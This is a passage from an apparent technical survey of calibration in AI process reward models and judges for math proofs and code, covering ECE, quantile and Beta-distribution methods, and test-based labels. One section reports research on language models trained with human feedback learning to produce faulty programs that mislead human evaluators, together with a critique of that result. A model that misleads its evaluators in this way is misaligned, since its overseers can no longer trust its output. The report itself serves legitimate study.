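Judges that score well on individual steps also do less well on whole solutions, because small error rates add up. A judge that accepts each correct step 97% of the time will accept every step of a correct eight-step solution only 78% of the time. The FuturixAI judge's F1 for finding the first wrong step was 0.772, compared with 0.722 for the process reward model and 0.682 for the ordinary judge.

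Fitting a single cutoff to a mixture of problems, using 100 labels, raised the judge's F1 on both harder sets (from 0.705 to 0.736 on OlympiadBench, and from 0.716 to 0.737 on Omni-MATH) but lowered it from 0.858 to 0.816 on grade-school problems. A cutoff that suits hard problems seems to be wrong for easy ones, much as the correction fitted on mixed answers failed on hard ones.

The comparison with the process reward model isn't quite fair, because the FuturixAI judge is nearly four times its size. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that a 72-billion-parameter process reward model would probably score higher than the small one. ProcessBench had also been public since December 2024, long before the judge's backbone came out, so the backbone may have been trained on some of its labels.

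### Olympiad solutions and university proofs

ProcessBench's solutions come from models that are now old. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder competition problems and human-labeled solutions from much stronger models, with a label on each step. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones. When it had to find the first wrong step in a faulty solution, it succeeded 63% of the time. Weaker judges marked nearly every step correct, so most of their mistakes were wrong steps they accepted.

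The best recent evidence on confidence comes from university-level proofs. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge and gave it a reference solution. It reviewed each response eight times, and a response passed only if no review found a substantive error. Mathematicians then labelled 600 responses without seeing the reviews. The sample included extra responses with the rarer vote counts, and Fang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this.

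| Reviews that found no error | Share of all responses | Accepted by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| None | 31.8% | 2.8% |

Here, verdicts are more often mistaken when repeated reviews disagree. The reviews split on 26% of the responses, which account for two thirds of the mistaken verdicts. If experts checked only those responses, about 6% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. Treating unanimous verdicts as certain and split ones as doubtful gives an AUROC of about 0.74, slightly higher than Ye and colleagues found.

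The table also suggests that the judge would be more accurate if it also passed responses with 7 of 8 votes. The experts accepted more than two thirds of these responses, which the strict rule rejected. Passing them would raise agreement with the experts from 86% to 89%. It would also lower the AUROC to about 0.68, because it would correct many of the mistakes that had split votes. A developer who chose between the two rules by AUROC would pick the less accurate one.

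Unanimous reviews were still wrong about 9% of the responses they passed, and more reviews by the same judge may not help there. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker on 21 research-level proofs. The flawed proofs in one group were especially hard to catch because they contained false mathematics that looked rigorous and that the model did not recognize as false.

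Human labels are also less reliable at this level. A second expert labelled 180 of Fang and colleagues' responses, and the two experts agreed on whether to accept a response in 89% of cases. When both rejected a response, they named the same first wrong step 52.8% of the time, and steps no more than one apart 76.9% of the time. On proofs like these, a judge could match one expert's choice of first wrong step only about as often as another expert would. A test that scores the exact step would therefore count some of the judge's reasonable verdicts as confident mistakes.

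### Proofs that few models can write

Most attempted proofs at research level fail, and this low base rate affects every measure. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove lemmas from research papers. An AI judge passed 7% to 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the generator. Experts reviewed 44 of the passed proofs and confirmed 67% to 83% of them. A fairly good judge would produce similar numbers. Suppose 8% of the proofs are right, and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones. It then passes 10% of all proofs, and only 72% of those are right. An acceptance that would be trustworthy on ProcessBench therefore needs further checking here.

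Calibration error can also be low simply because few answers are correct. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each proof. An external verifier accepted 2.0% of the proofs from one version of Claude Opus 4.8, whose calibration error was only 1.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at one of its settings, had an acceptance rate of 15.6% and a calibration error of 4.3%. The lower error doesn't show that Opus judges its own proofs better, because a model that gave every proof about 2% confidence would do just as well. *TCSAlgBench* warns that these figures don't show whether Opus can pick out its few accepted proofs. The confidence scores come from the models that wrote the proofs, not from a reward model, but the same caution applies to any reward model tested on these problems.

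One way to handle unreliable verdicts is to let the judge decline to certify an answer. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrote a generator's solution as a chain of formal-looking steps and answered only if AI judges certified the chain. On AIME problems this raised the share of answers that matched the key by 46 percentage points, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 31 points, with 35% answered. Much of this gain comes from answering less often. Choosing answers by agreement among the generator's own attempts, at the same output length and with 35% answered, gave 82.9% correct, against 87.6% for certification, a difference within the noise.

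Gupta and colleagues also had another language model read the certified chains, and it accepted only 61% to 68% of them. Some of the certified answers may rest on faulty steps, or the second model may be too strict. Telling which would require labels from people or a formal proof checker.

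## Confidence checked against sampled continuations

Human labelers mark each step right or wrong, so checking whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct requires many steps with that score. Sampling continuations gives each partial solution its own estimated success rate. If a generator correctly finishes a partial solution in two of eight attempts and the reward model scored it at 0.9, the score was almost certainly too high for that partial solution. This comparison requires reading the score as a forecast of that particular generator's success.

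### Scores that run high

Park and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six small open generators, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For calibration, they drew 500 questions from the MATH training set. Each generator wrote eight solutions to each question, then eight continuations from every step of every solution. That makes 32,000 continuations per generator for each step position, or 320,000 if the solutions have ten steps. The test problems were MATH500 and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

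The main reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained. Nearly all its errors were overestimates. When the generator was R1-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the Brier score on AIME was 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 0.402 of that. The errors were larger on AIME than on MATH500. On MATH500 they were largest with the weakest generator, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, where the ECE was 0.279, compared with 0.098 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model.

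Calling the reward model "overconfident" is slightly unfair, since Zhang and colleagues trained it largely to recognise valid steps, not to predict whether a particular generator would succeed.

### Predicting quantiles

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's single output with three, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. Write $\tilde p$ for the measured success rate of a partial solution and $\hat r_\beta$ for the estimate of quantile $\beta$. The loss for one quantile is

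$$L_\beta = \beta \max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r_\beta) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\ \hat r_\beta - \tilde p)$$

and the training loss is the average over the three. An estimate that is too low costs $\beta$ for each unit of error, and one that is too high costs $1-\beta$. For the 10% quantile, an estimate 0.1 too high costs 0.09, while one 0.1 too low costs 0.01. Training therefore pushes the estimate down until the two costs balance, which happens when

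$$(1-\beta)\,P(\tilde p < \hat r_\beta) = \beta\,P(\tilde p > \hat r_\beta)$$

At that point, the measured rate falls below the estimate a fraction $\beta$ of the time, which is one time in ten for the 10% quantile.

All three outputs start equal to the original score. Training then adjusts them, along with small corrections to every fourth layer of the network. Park and colleagues still use the original score to choose among finished answers.

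They also tried simpler corrections, such as dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. These apply one curve to every score, so a 0.9 becomes the same number on an easy problem and on a contest problem. They helped with the weakest generator, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but did badly on AIME. Agnihotri and Kapoor's two-parameter fit failed on hard problems for much the same reason. The quantile version can do better because its correction depends on the problem and on the solution so far.

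One weakness of the quantile loss is that it treats the measured success rate as the true rate. Suppose the true rate from some point is exactly 0.5, and the reward model has learned this. The number of successes in eight continuations will still vary, and its 10% quantile is two. The loss therefore trains the model to output 0.25 for the 10% quantile, even though the model has no uncertainty about the true rate. The predicted range combines the model's uncertainty with the noise of a small sample.

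### What the AIME figures are worth

Retraining cut the ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 from 0.279 to 0.094. The improvement for the Qwen mathematics model was much smaller, from 0.098 to 0.086. On AIME, which the reward model had not seen in calibration, the figures look more dramatic:

| Generator | Single attempts that were right | ECE before | ECE after | Equally weighted error (ACE) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
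| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.283 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.157 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.126 |

A reward model that gave every partial solution a score of zero would do well here too. Its ECE would equal the average success rate, which should be close to the share of single attempts that were right. (Averaged over a generator's own solutions, the chance of success partway through equals the chance at the start. The match is only rough, because long solutions contribute more steps.)

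Always predicting zero would give the same ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would give an ECE of about 0.027, well below the 0.078 after retraining. It would probably also have a lower Brier score than the retrained model's 0.041. Squaring a success rate can't make it larger, so the Brier score of a constant zero is at most about 0.027. For the next three generators in the table, the constant and the retrained model perform about equally well.

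Only R1-Qwen-7B shows a clear gain, with an ECE of 0.069 against about 0.14 for the constant. Its errors also became balanced, with overestimates falling from 97% of the Brier score before retraining to about half afterwards. A constant score of 0.14 would have an ECE near zero because it matches the base rate, but nobody could have chosen that number without AIME results. The retrained model lowered its scores to roughly the right level on problems much harder than those it had trained on.

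ACE, in the last column, groups the scores as ECE does but gives every group equal weight, so a group with five partial solutions counts as much as a group with five thousand. For Llama-3.1-8B, ACE fell only from 0.458 to 0.399. Most of that generator's partial solutions have almost no chance of leading to a correct answer and get low scores, which keeps ECE low. The few higher scores are badly calibrated. Small groups are noisy, so the true gap may be less than 0.399, but a developer who acts on high scores is relying on these small groups.

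Good calibration also doesn't imply good ranking. Park and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B, the reward model that accepted most wrong steps on PRMBench, was fairly well calibrated before retraining. But when it chose among 64 answers by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, only 62.8% of its choices were right, compared with 75.6% of single attempts. The badly calibrated Qwen reward model reached 86.4%. After retraining, the Qwen model was also the better calibrated of the two, so it seems better to start with a model that ranks well, even if its scores are inflated.

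### One score for every generator

Training can't remove all of the overestimation, because the reward model's input doesn't identify which generator will continue the solution. On MATH500, single attempts by Llama-3.2-1B were right 22.6% of the time, and those by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model 79.9%. If both continued from the same line of the same solution, the reward model would give them the same score. On a problem where their success rates match those averages, a score of 0.51 would be about 0.29 too high for the Llama model and about 0.29 too low for the Qwen model.

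Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write this down as a sum. Let $q_1$ be the success rate of the generator whose continuations trained the reward model, $q_2$ the success rate of the generator now in use, and $r$ the score. Then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

If the first generator succeeds 75% of the time from some point and the second 30% of the time, a score of 0.7 is 0.05 too low for the first but 0.4 too high for the second. The 0.05 gap is the reward model's own error, which better training can reduce. The 0.45 difference between the generators' success rates would remain even if the reward model had learned everything it could from its data.

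To isolate the second bracket, Qiao and colleagues had a weak 2-billion-parameter model write the continuations. The errors tended towards overestimation on problems like the training data, and more strongly on unfamiliar ones. When the continuations came from the original source, errors on familiar problems were centred on zero.

Park and colleagues deal with this by calibrating a separate version of the reward model for each generator. This works, but only until the generator changes. Training the generator further changes the success rates that the reward model was fitted to, and the developer would need to sample new continuations to find out by how much.

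### What misplaced confidence costs

Park and colleagues wanted calibrated scores so that they could decide how many attempts each problem deserves. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least one success with probability $C$, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. With a target of 99% and a true $p$ of 0.3, the formula gives 12.9, so 13 attempts. If the reward model puts $p$ at 0.9, the formula asks for only 2. Two attempts at a true rate of 0.3 produce a right answer $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of the time, a long way short of 99%.

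Underestimating $p$ does less harm than overestimating it. If $p$ is really 0.9 and the score is 0.3, the developer wastes computing by running 13 attempts where 2 would have been enough, but a right answer is almost certainly among them. Overestimates lose right answers, so Park and colleagues put the 10% quantile into the formula instead of the middle estimate.

With the uncorrected Qwen reward model, a limit of 64 attempts per problem and a 99% target, the formula allowed an average of 1.04 attempts on MATH500 problems, regardless of the generator. Accuracy was the same as for single attempts. The formula allows only one attempt when the score is at least 0.99, so nearly every question must have scored that high before the generator had written anything. This fits a reward model trained to spot errors, since an empty solution contains none.

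| Generator on MATH500 | One attempt | All 64 attempts | Adaptive, uncorrected scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Share of the 64 used (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

For the two stronger generators, the corrected scores recover most of the benefit of 64 attempts with a third or less of that budget. On AIME, the method used 91% to 100% of the full budget because nearly every problem looked hard. This is the correct response to hard problems, but it saves almost nothing. Accuracy on AIME rose in some cases and fell in others, but these differences don't mean much because each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points.

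The formula guarantees only that a right answer will be among the attempts, and the reward model still has to pick it out. Park and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for the 10% quantile. If the target is 99%, the estimate lies below the true rate 90% of the time, and there is no limit on attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 89% or higher. The proof assumes that the test problems come from the same source as the calibration problems, which AIME problems do not.

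### Whole curves instead of three points

A single estimate of a problem's success rate can lead to too few attempts, even when it's accurate on average. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The mean is 0.5, for which the formula gives 7 attempts. At least one of the 7 will almost certainly succeed if the rate is 0.9, but the chance is only 52% if the rate is 0.1, so the overall chance is 76% instead of the intended 99%. Raising $n$ until the chance averaged over both cases reaches 99% gives 38 attempts.

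Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, do this averaging over a full curve of possible success rates. They criticise the quantile method for fixing its quantiles before training and fitting each one separately, which can make the estimate for the 90% quantile lower than the one for the 50% quantile. They instead use conditional optimal transport to learn a map from the reward model's raw scores to measured success rates. In one dimension, the optimal way to move one distribution onto another always preserves order, so the lowest tenth goes to the lowest tenth and so on. The map is therefore a quantile curve in which a higher quantile can't have a lower estimate, and a developer can read any quantile from it without retraining. "Conditional" means that the map depends on the reward model's internal state, so different partial solutions get different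 curves.

On MATH500, transport cut the ECE by 70% on average across six generators, compared with 47% for the researchers' own version of the quantile method. But they computed those figures on all the calibration data, including problems they had used for training. On the AIME problems, which were new to both methods, transport cut the ECE by 52% on average and the quantile method by 25%.

The ECE was still large after these reductions. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues reduced it from 0.770 to 0.423 with transport and to 0.433 with quantiles. For the same generator and reward model, Park and colleagues reported 0.508 for the raw scores and 0.069 with quantiles. The two quantile methods differ, since Ma and colleagues trained only an output layer on stored internal states. But the raw scores involve no retraining, so the gap between 0.770 and 0.508 must come from which partial solutions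 each group counted or how it computed the scores.

An ECE of 0.423 is also worse than a constant score of zero would get. Almost all of the raw error was overestimation, by about 0.77 on average. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the average success rate was at most about 0.23, and a constant zero would have an ECE no higher than that. Transport greatly improved the scores on these problems, but they were still much too high.

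Ma and colleagues also report that their method fails when the reward model's signals are poor, because no calibration can correct them. When ReasonEval-7B scored the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on MATH500, transport worsened the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216.

A predicted range can be tested directly by checking whether the measured rate falls below the 10% estimate one time in ten, below the 50% estimate half the time, and so on. Ma and colleagues use this check to decide when to stop training. Running it on AIME would show how well the range holds up on unfamiliar kinds of problems, which an ECE computed from a single averaged score cannot show.

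### Counts and a learned reliability

The quantile method treats a success rate of 0.5 from eight continuations as an exact measurement. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested JEV) keep the counts and let the training loss account for the noise. Their reward model, BetaPRM, gives two numbers for each partial solution: a mean $\mu$, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which says how tightly the possible success rates cluster around that mean. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

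$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With a mean of 0.8, a concentration $\kappa$ of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, and a concentration of 15 gives 0.1. The concentration can be read as an amount of evidence, so a mean of 0.8 with a concentration of 15 is like having seen 12 successes and 3 failures.

The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each point. Li and colleagues train the model to make the observed count as probable as possible, assuming that the true rate comes from the Beta distribution and the count then comes from 16 independent attempts at that rate. With a mean of 0.8, the probabilities of two possible counts are as follows:

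| Successes out of 16 | Concentration 15 | Concentration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

A high concentration lowers the loss when the count lands near the mean and raises it sharply when it doesn't. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives high concentrations only to partial solutions where its mean is usually close. A second term in the loss also penalises the concentration in proportion to the gap between the mean and the observed rate. This term doesn't affect the mean, so that the model doesn't go back to fitting the noisy rate exactly.

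Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on about 3.2 million steps from problems that include images, because they knew of no other public training set with the raw counts. BetaPRM then picked one of 16 answers to each problem in four mathematics benchmarks. It scored each answer by averaging the step means and subtracting a penalty for steps with a high standard deviation. Its choices were correct more often than those of an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying language model.

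Those gains are useful but modest. It's hard to say how much the concentration contributed, because BetaPRM differs from the ordinary model in both the loss that trained its mean and the penalty on uncertain steps. Li and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty and the cutoff for "uncertain" from a grid of 15 combinations. If they chose the best combination on the test problems, some of the gain comes from that choice, and the ordinary model had no such settings to tune.

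### Whether low reliability marks wrong scores

A simple, direct test would be to run perhaps a hundred continuations from each partial solution to a set of new problems, which would give an accurate success rate for each one. The scores could then be compared with these rates to see whether they are less accurate where the concentration is low. It would be important to compare solutions with similar means, because the formula for $\sigma$ gives scores near 0.5 a large standard deviation whatever the concentration. Li and colleagues don't report this test, and their evidence is less direct.

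The average concentration drops early in training and then recovers, with the top tenth of partial solutions recovering the most. The model therefore gives different concentrations to different partial solutions, but this doesn't show that its more confident predictions are more accurate.

The standard deviation also determines how much computing the system uses. The system samples four answers and stops if the best one's pessimistic score beats every other answer's optimistic score. If not, it cuts off a promising alternative at a doubtful step and samples new continuations from there, up to 16 answers in total. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than sampling all 16 answers from scratch and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate.

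To test whether the learned concentration mattered, Li and colleagues ran the same system with the ordinary reward model and a stand-in for uncertainty, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which depends only on the score. BetaPRM did better by about 2.1 points on average with one underlying model and 1.8 with another. But its lead in plain answer selection with the same two models was 3.4 and 2.7 points, so a better mean could account for the whole advantage. Running the system with BetaPRM's own mean and the stand-in uncertainty would test whether the learned concentration also contributes.

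The result on VisualProcessBench is the closest thing to a test against an outside truth, because people labelled each step of the benchmark's solutions to problems with images. Li and colleagues lowered each BetaPRM score by half its standard deviation before comparing it with a cutoff. Across four underlying models, overall F1 was the same as the ordinary model's with one, higher by 1.2 and 0.7 points with two, and lower by 0.6 points with the fourth. If low concentration reliably marked the wrong scores, this adjustment should have helped more, though the difference between a valid step and a promising one may partly explain the result.

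### Lower scores where the ensemble disagrees

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM (October 2026), tries to reduce both parts of the error in their sum. It puts 20 scoring heads on one shared language model. To correct the reward model's errors, a small network learns from held-out data which heads best predict the success counts for a given kind of partial solution, and gives those heads more weight. To correct for a weaker generator, a second adjustment multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is that head's score.

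The second adjustment moves the combined score close to the lowest score among the heads that the small network weights heavily. If two heads start with equal weight and score a partial solution at 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one ends up with about 55 times the weight of the higher, and the combined score is 0.704. When all the heads agree, the adjustment does nothing. If every head learned from a strong generator to give 0.8, the score stays at 0.8 even if the current generator succeeds only 30% of the time. Disagreement among the heads is therefore at best a rough substitute for information about the generator.

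Qiao and colleagues took 1,000 partial solutions from each of four benchmarks for their test. They used InternVL3-8B to generate 16 continuations of each partial solution, then had a language model compare the final answers with the answer key.

| Reward model | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy choosing among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 0.257 | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.7% |
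| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM was worse calibrated than the ordinary model here, and its advantage in choosing answers shrank to 0.7 points, or 0.1 with a different generator, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers who ran this comparison were promoting a competing method, and the generator and some of the benchmarks differ from those in Li and colleagues' tests. It therefore isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the gains of 1.3 to 3.4 points depend on the setting. BayesianPRM's lead over the ordinary model also fell, from 1.5 points to 0.8, when the generator changed.

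BetaPRM's poor calibration isn't surprising, because its training labels came from continuations sampled from other models in the InternVL family. Even a loss that handled the noise in those counts perfectly would learn those models' success rates, not those of the generator under test. The learned concentration can therefore be high, and justified for the models that produced the data, while the score is badly wrong for the current generator.

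Qiao and colleagues also tested how much the choice of generator matters. They replaced the labels on the held-out fifth of the data with the results of 16 continuations by InternVL3-8B, the generator under test. When the small weighting network used these labels, BayesianPRM's ECE fell by about a third, from 0.186 to 0.126, and its Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123. The quantile method, which they adapted to problems with images and retrained on the same labels, had an ECE of 0.187.

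## Judging code that unit tests can check

A program is easier to check than a mathematics solution in one respect. A solution can reach the right final answer by luck, but a program has to give the right result on many inputs, and luck rarely lasts that long. A test suite lists those inputs with the expected results. A program called a test harness runs the code on each input in a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage) and stops it if it takes too long. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, write the usual label for a program $y$ and a task $x$ as

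$$E(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every hidden test for } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This label is strict because a program must pass every test to get a 1. A program that fails one test out of fifty gets a 0, as does one that doesn't start or one that is correct but runs too slowly. Neither the generator nor the reward model sees the tests. The reward model reads the task and the program and gives a probability that the label is 1, and a tester compares these probabilities with the labels in the same way as for mathematics answers. Some test suites are weak or contain mistakes, which can make the labels wrong.

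### Reading a program and running it

Suppose the task is to return the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list, and a generator writes this:

```python
def best_run(nums):
    best = current = 0
    for n in nums:
        current = max(0, current + n)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

For the list 2, −5, 4, 1, the program correctly returns 5. It works on every list with at least one non-negative number. For −3, −1, −2, the answer should be −1, but the program returns 0, the sum of an empty run, which the task rules out. If 19 of the 20 hidden tests contain a positive number and the other contains only negative numbers, the program passes 19 tests and is labeled "fail".

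A reader can find this bug only by thinking of a list with nothing but negative numbers and working through it, whereas a test suite catches it if it includes one such list. The code is very close to a well-known method that would be correct if the task allowed an empty run. A reward model that relies on resemblance to correct programs would therefore give it a high score, and among wrong programs, the model would be most confident in those that differ from a correct one by a detail.

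### A calibrated judge on short Python programs

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the FuturixAI judge on 1,024 programs for MBPP+, a set of introductory Python problems with a strengthened test suite. The same judge scored 1,024 answers to MATH problems.

| | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 36% | 60% |
| Answers scored above 0.9 | 128 | 487 |
| Share of those that were right | 87% | 74% |
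| ECE, raw scores | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| ECE, correction fitted on mathematics | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| ECE, correction fitted on 100 code labels | | 0.090 |

(The 0.048 flatters the judge, because the correction came from the same mathematics answers.)

The judge scored nearly half of the 1,024 programs above 0.9, rating them almost certain to be correct. About 410 of the programs failed their tests, and about 127 of those, nearly a third, had scored above 0.9. On mathematics, the judge gave scores that high to about 17 of 655 wrong answers, or under 3%.

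The base rate partly explained the inflated scores on hard mathematics problems, but it can't explain them on code. The correction was fitted where 36% of answers were right, so it should leave the scores too low here, where 60% of the programs are right. Instead, the top scores are too high, still above 0.85 after the correction. The judge evidently rates many failing programs as likely to be correct.

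Refitting with 100 code labels lowered the ECE in 19 of 20 random splits. The lower ECE matters to anyone who accepts programs above a fixed score, but refitting doesn't improve the ranking. The ordinary judge on the same backbone started with a higher ECE, 0.211, and the mathematics correction raised it to 0.233.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the poor result to the judge not running the code, which prevents it from seeing the edge case that fails a hidden test. That is probably part of the explanation. But Skywork-Reward-V2, the preference-trained reward model in their comparison, ranked the programs better than the FuturixAI judge did, with about a third of the parameters and without running anything either. The text of the programs must therefore contain some of the information that the FuturixAI judge missed. The FuturixAI judge was still well ahead on average across all five domains,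 so a reward model chosen by its average may not be the best one for code.

These are type 1 results, about ranking programs. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report how well the judge's confidence separates its correct verdicts on code from its mistakes, but a good type 2 result is unlikely given the 127 failing programs above 0.9.

### Predicting what a run would show

In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model solely to predict the results of running a new unit test for an existing Java, Python or Go file. From the text alone, the model predicts whether the test suite will still compile and run with the new test, whether the suite will execute more of the file's lines, and whether it will catch more mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate error.

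The average F1 over the three predictions was 0.69. On the usual definition, a model that always answered "yes" would get 0.67 if half of the true answers were "yes", so 0.69 may be modest or fair, depending on the actual share. The score shows that predicting execution from text is hard even for a model trained on the results of real runs. It can't be compared with the figures for MBPP+, because the model judges tests rather than the programs they check.

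Judges can also favour failing code because they are scoring something other than correctness. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) had nine models complete 1,800 pieces of code in six languages. Hidden tests checked the completions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them out of 10 for relevance and helpfulness.

| Generator | Passed hidden tests | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
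| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

The two generators that the judge rated highest passed fewer tests than the other three. The judge wasn't asked to rate correctness, so Kumarappan and colleagues expected its scores to diverge somewhat from the test results, and the scores don't show how it would have rated correctness. But comparing the judge with human raters would not have revealed the problem. On 450 completions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average scores of three people who rated the same two qualities. Training a generator on either kind of rating would reward completions that look useful in context, whether or not they work.

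### Human evaluators of programs

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that students approved more of an AI model's programs after it was trained, although the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model failed both before and after training, the rate of false approvals rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The students could write their own tests and run the programs, but the trained generator's faulty programs often passed every test they thought of. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. A reward based on the two easiest tests had correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as one student's correlation with another (0.63) and higher than that of the full test suite (0.49).

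Each student also rated their confidence that the program was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. They more often gave high confidence to failing programs after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues caution against treating these ratings as probabilities, because the payments were designed to discourage answers of 50%. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%.

Later work has weakened the main conclusion, that ordinary training on human feedback teaches a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in the experiment on answering questions about long stories, the effect did not appear. The original setup had cut the stories so short that most questions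 could not be answered from the remaining text. In the programming experiment, it also cut off part of the task description for about 30% of the problems. The critics didn't rerun that experiment or repeat the human study, and the original researchers replied that such truncation is common in popular training software.

The students' results on these programs are still a valid measurement of human error, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such programs. The generator was also a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current ones. Much of the later work on coding models has removed people from this step and rewards test results directly, and Cao and He start from this approach.

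### The generator's own confidence

A generator's uncertainty about its own code is a different signal from a reward model's uncertainty about code it did not write. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang mostly measure the generator's uncertainty. They had four open coding models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write programs for HumanEval+ (164 short Python functions with strengthened tests), MBPP+ and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries).

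The study tested 17 signals computed from the finished code or from repeated samples, and six more computed before the model had written anything. For each pairing of a model with HumanEval+ or MBPP+, the best of the 17 signals separated failing programs from working ones with an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. The best signal varied between pairings, so a developer couldn't have chosen it in advance.

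On BigCodeBench, two of the models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder, had higher confidence in programs that failed than in programs that worked. CodeLlama's average confidence in its next word was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for working ones. Keeping only the 10% of programs with the highest confidence lowered the pass rate from 6.5% to zero for CodeLlama and from 8.2% to zero for QwenCoder.

Correcting the probabilities didn't fix this. Rathnasuriya and Yang report the Brier score next to a skill score, which compares it with the Brier score of a constant equal to the pass rate $p$:

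$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

A Platt fit cut CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench from 0.856 to 0.061, but its skill was only 0.001 because always predicting the 6.5% pass rate also scores 0.061. Across all four models and the two benchmarks where corrections were applied, the best skill any correction reached was 0.041.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made two of the model families more confident in their failing programs on MBPP+. OpenCoder's average confidence in these programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but its ability to distinguish them from working programs stayed close to chance. DeepSeek-Coder's ability to do so improved, from an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.57. A rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence of whether the confidence has become more informative.

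Asking the models to be cautious also failed. Rathnasuriya and Yang told them to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, with a heavy penalty for mistakes and none for "I don't know". In their example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but OpenCoder wrote a program that checks whether it is the sum of two squares.

Two of the 17 signals are closer to a reward model, because another model reads the task and the program and, without running the code, estimates the chance that it passes. Their AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, no better than the generator's own signals. The generators are small and no longer recent, and Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger models do better. The results still show that a generator's confidence is weak evidence that its program works, because the probability of each next word measures how typical the code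 is, and `best_run` is very typical code.

### A critic trained alongside the generator

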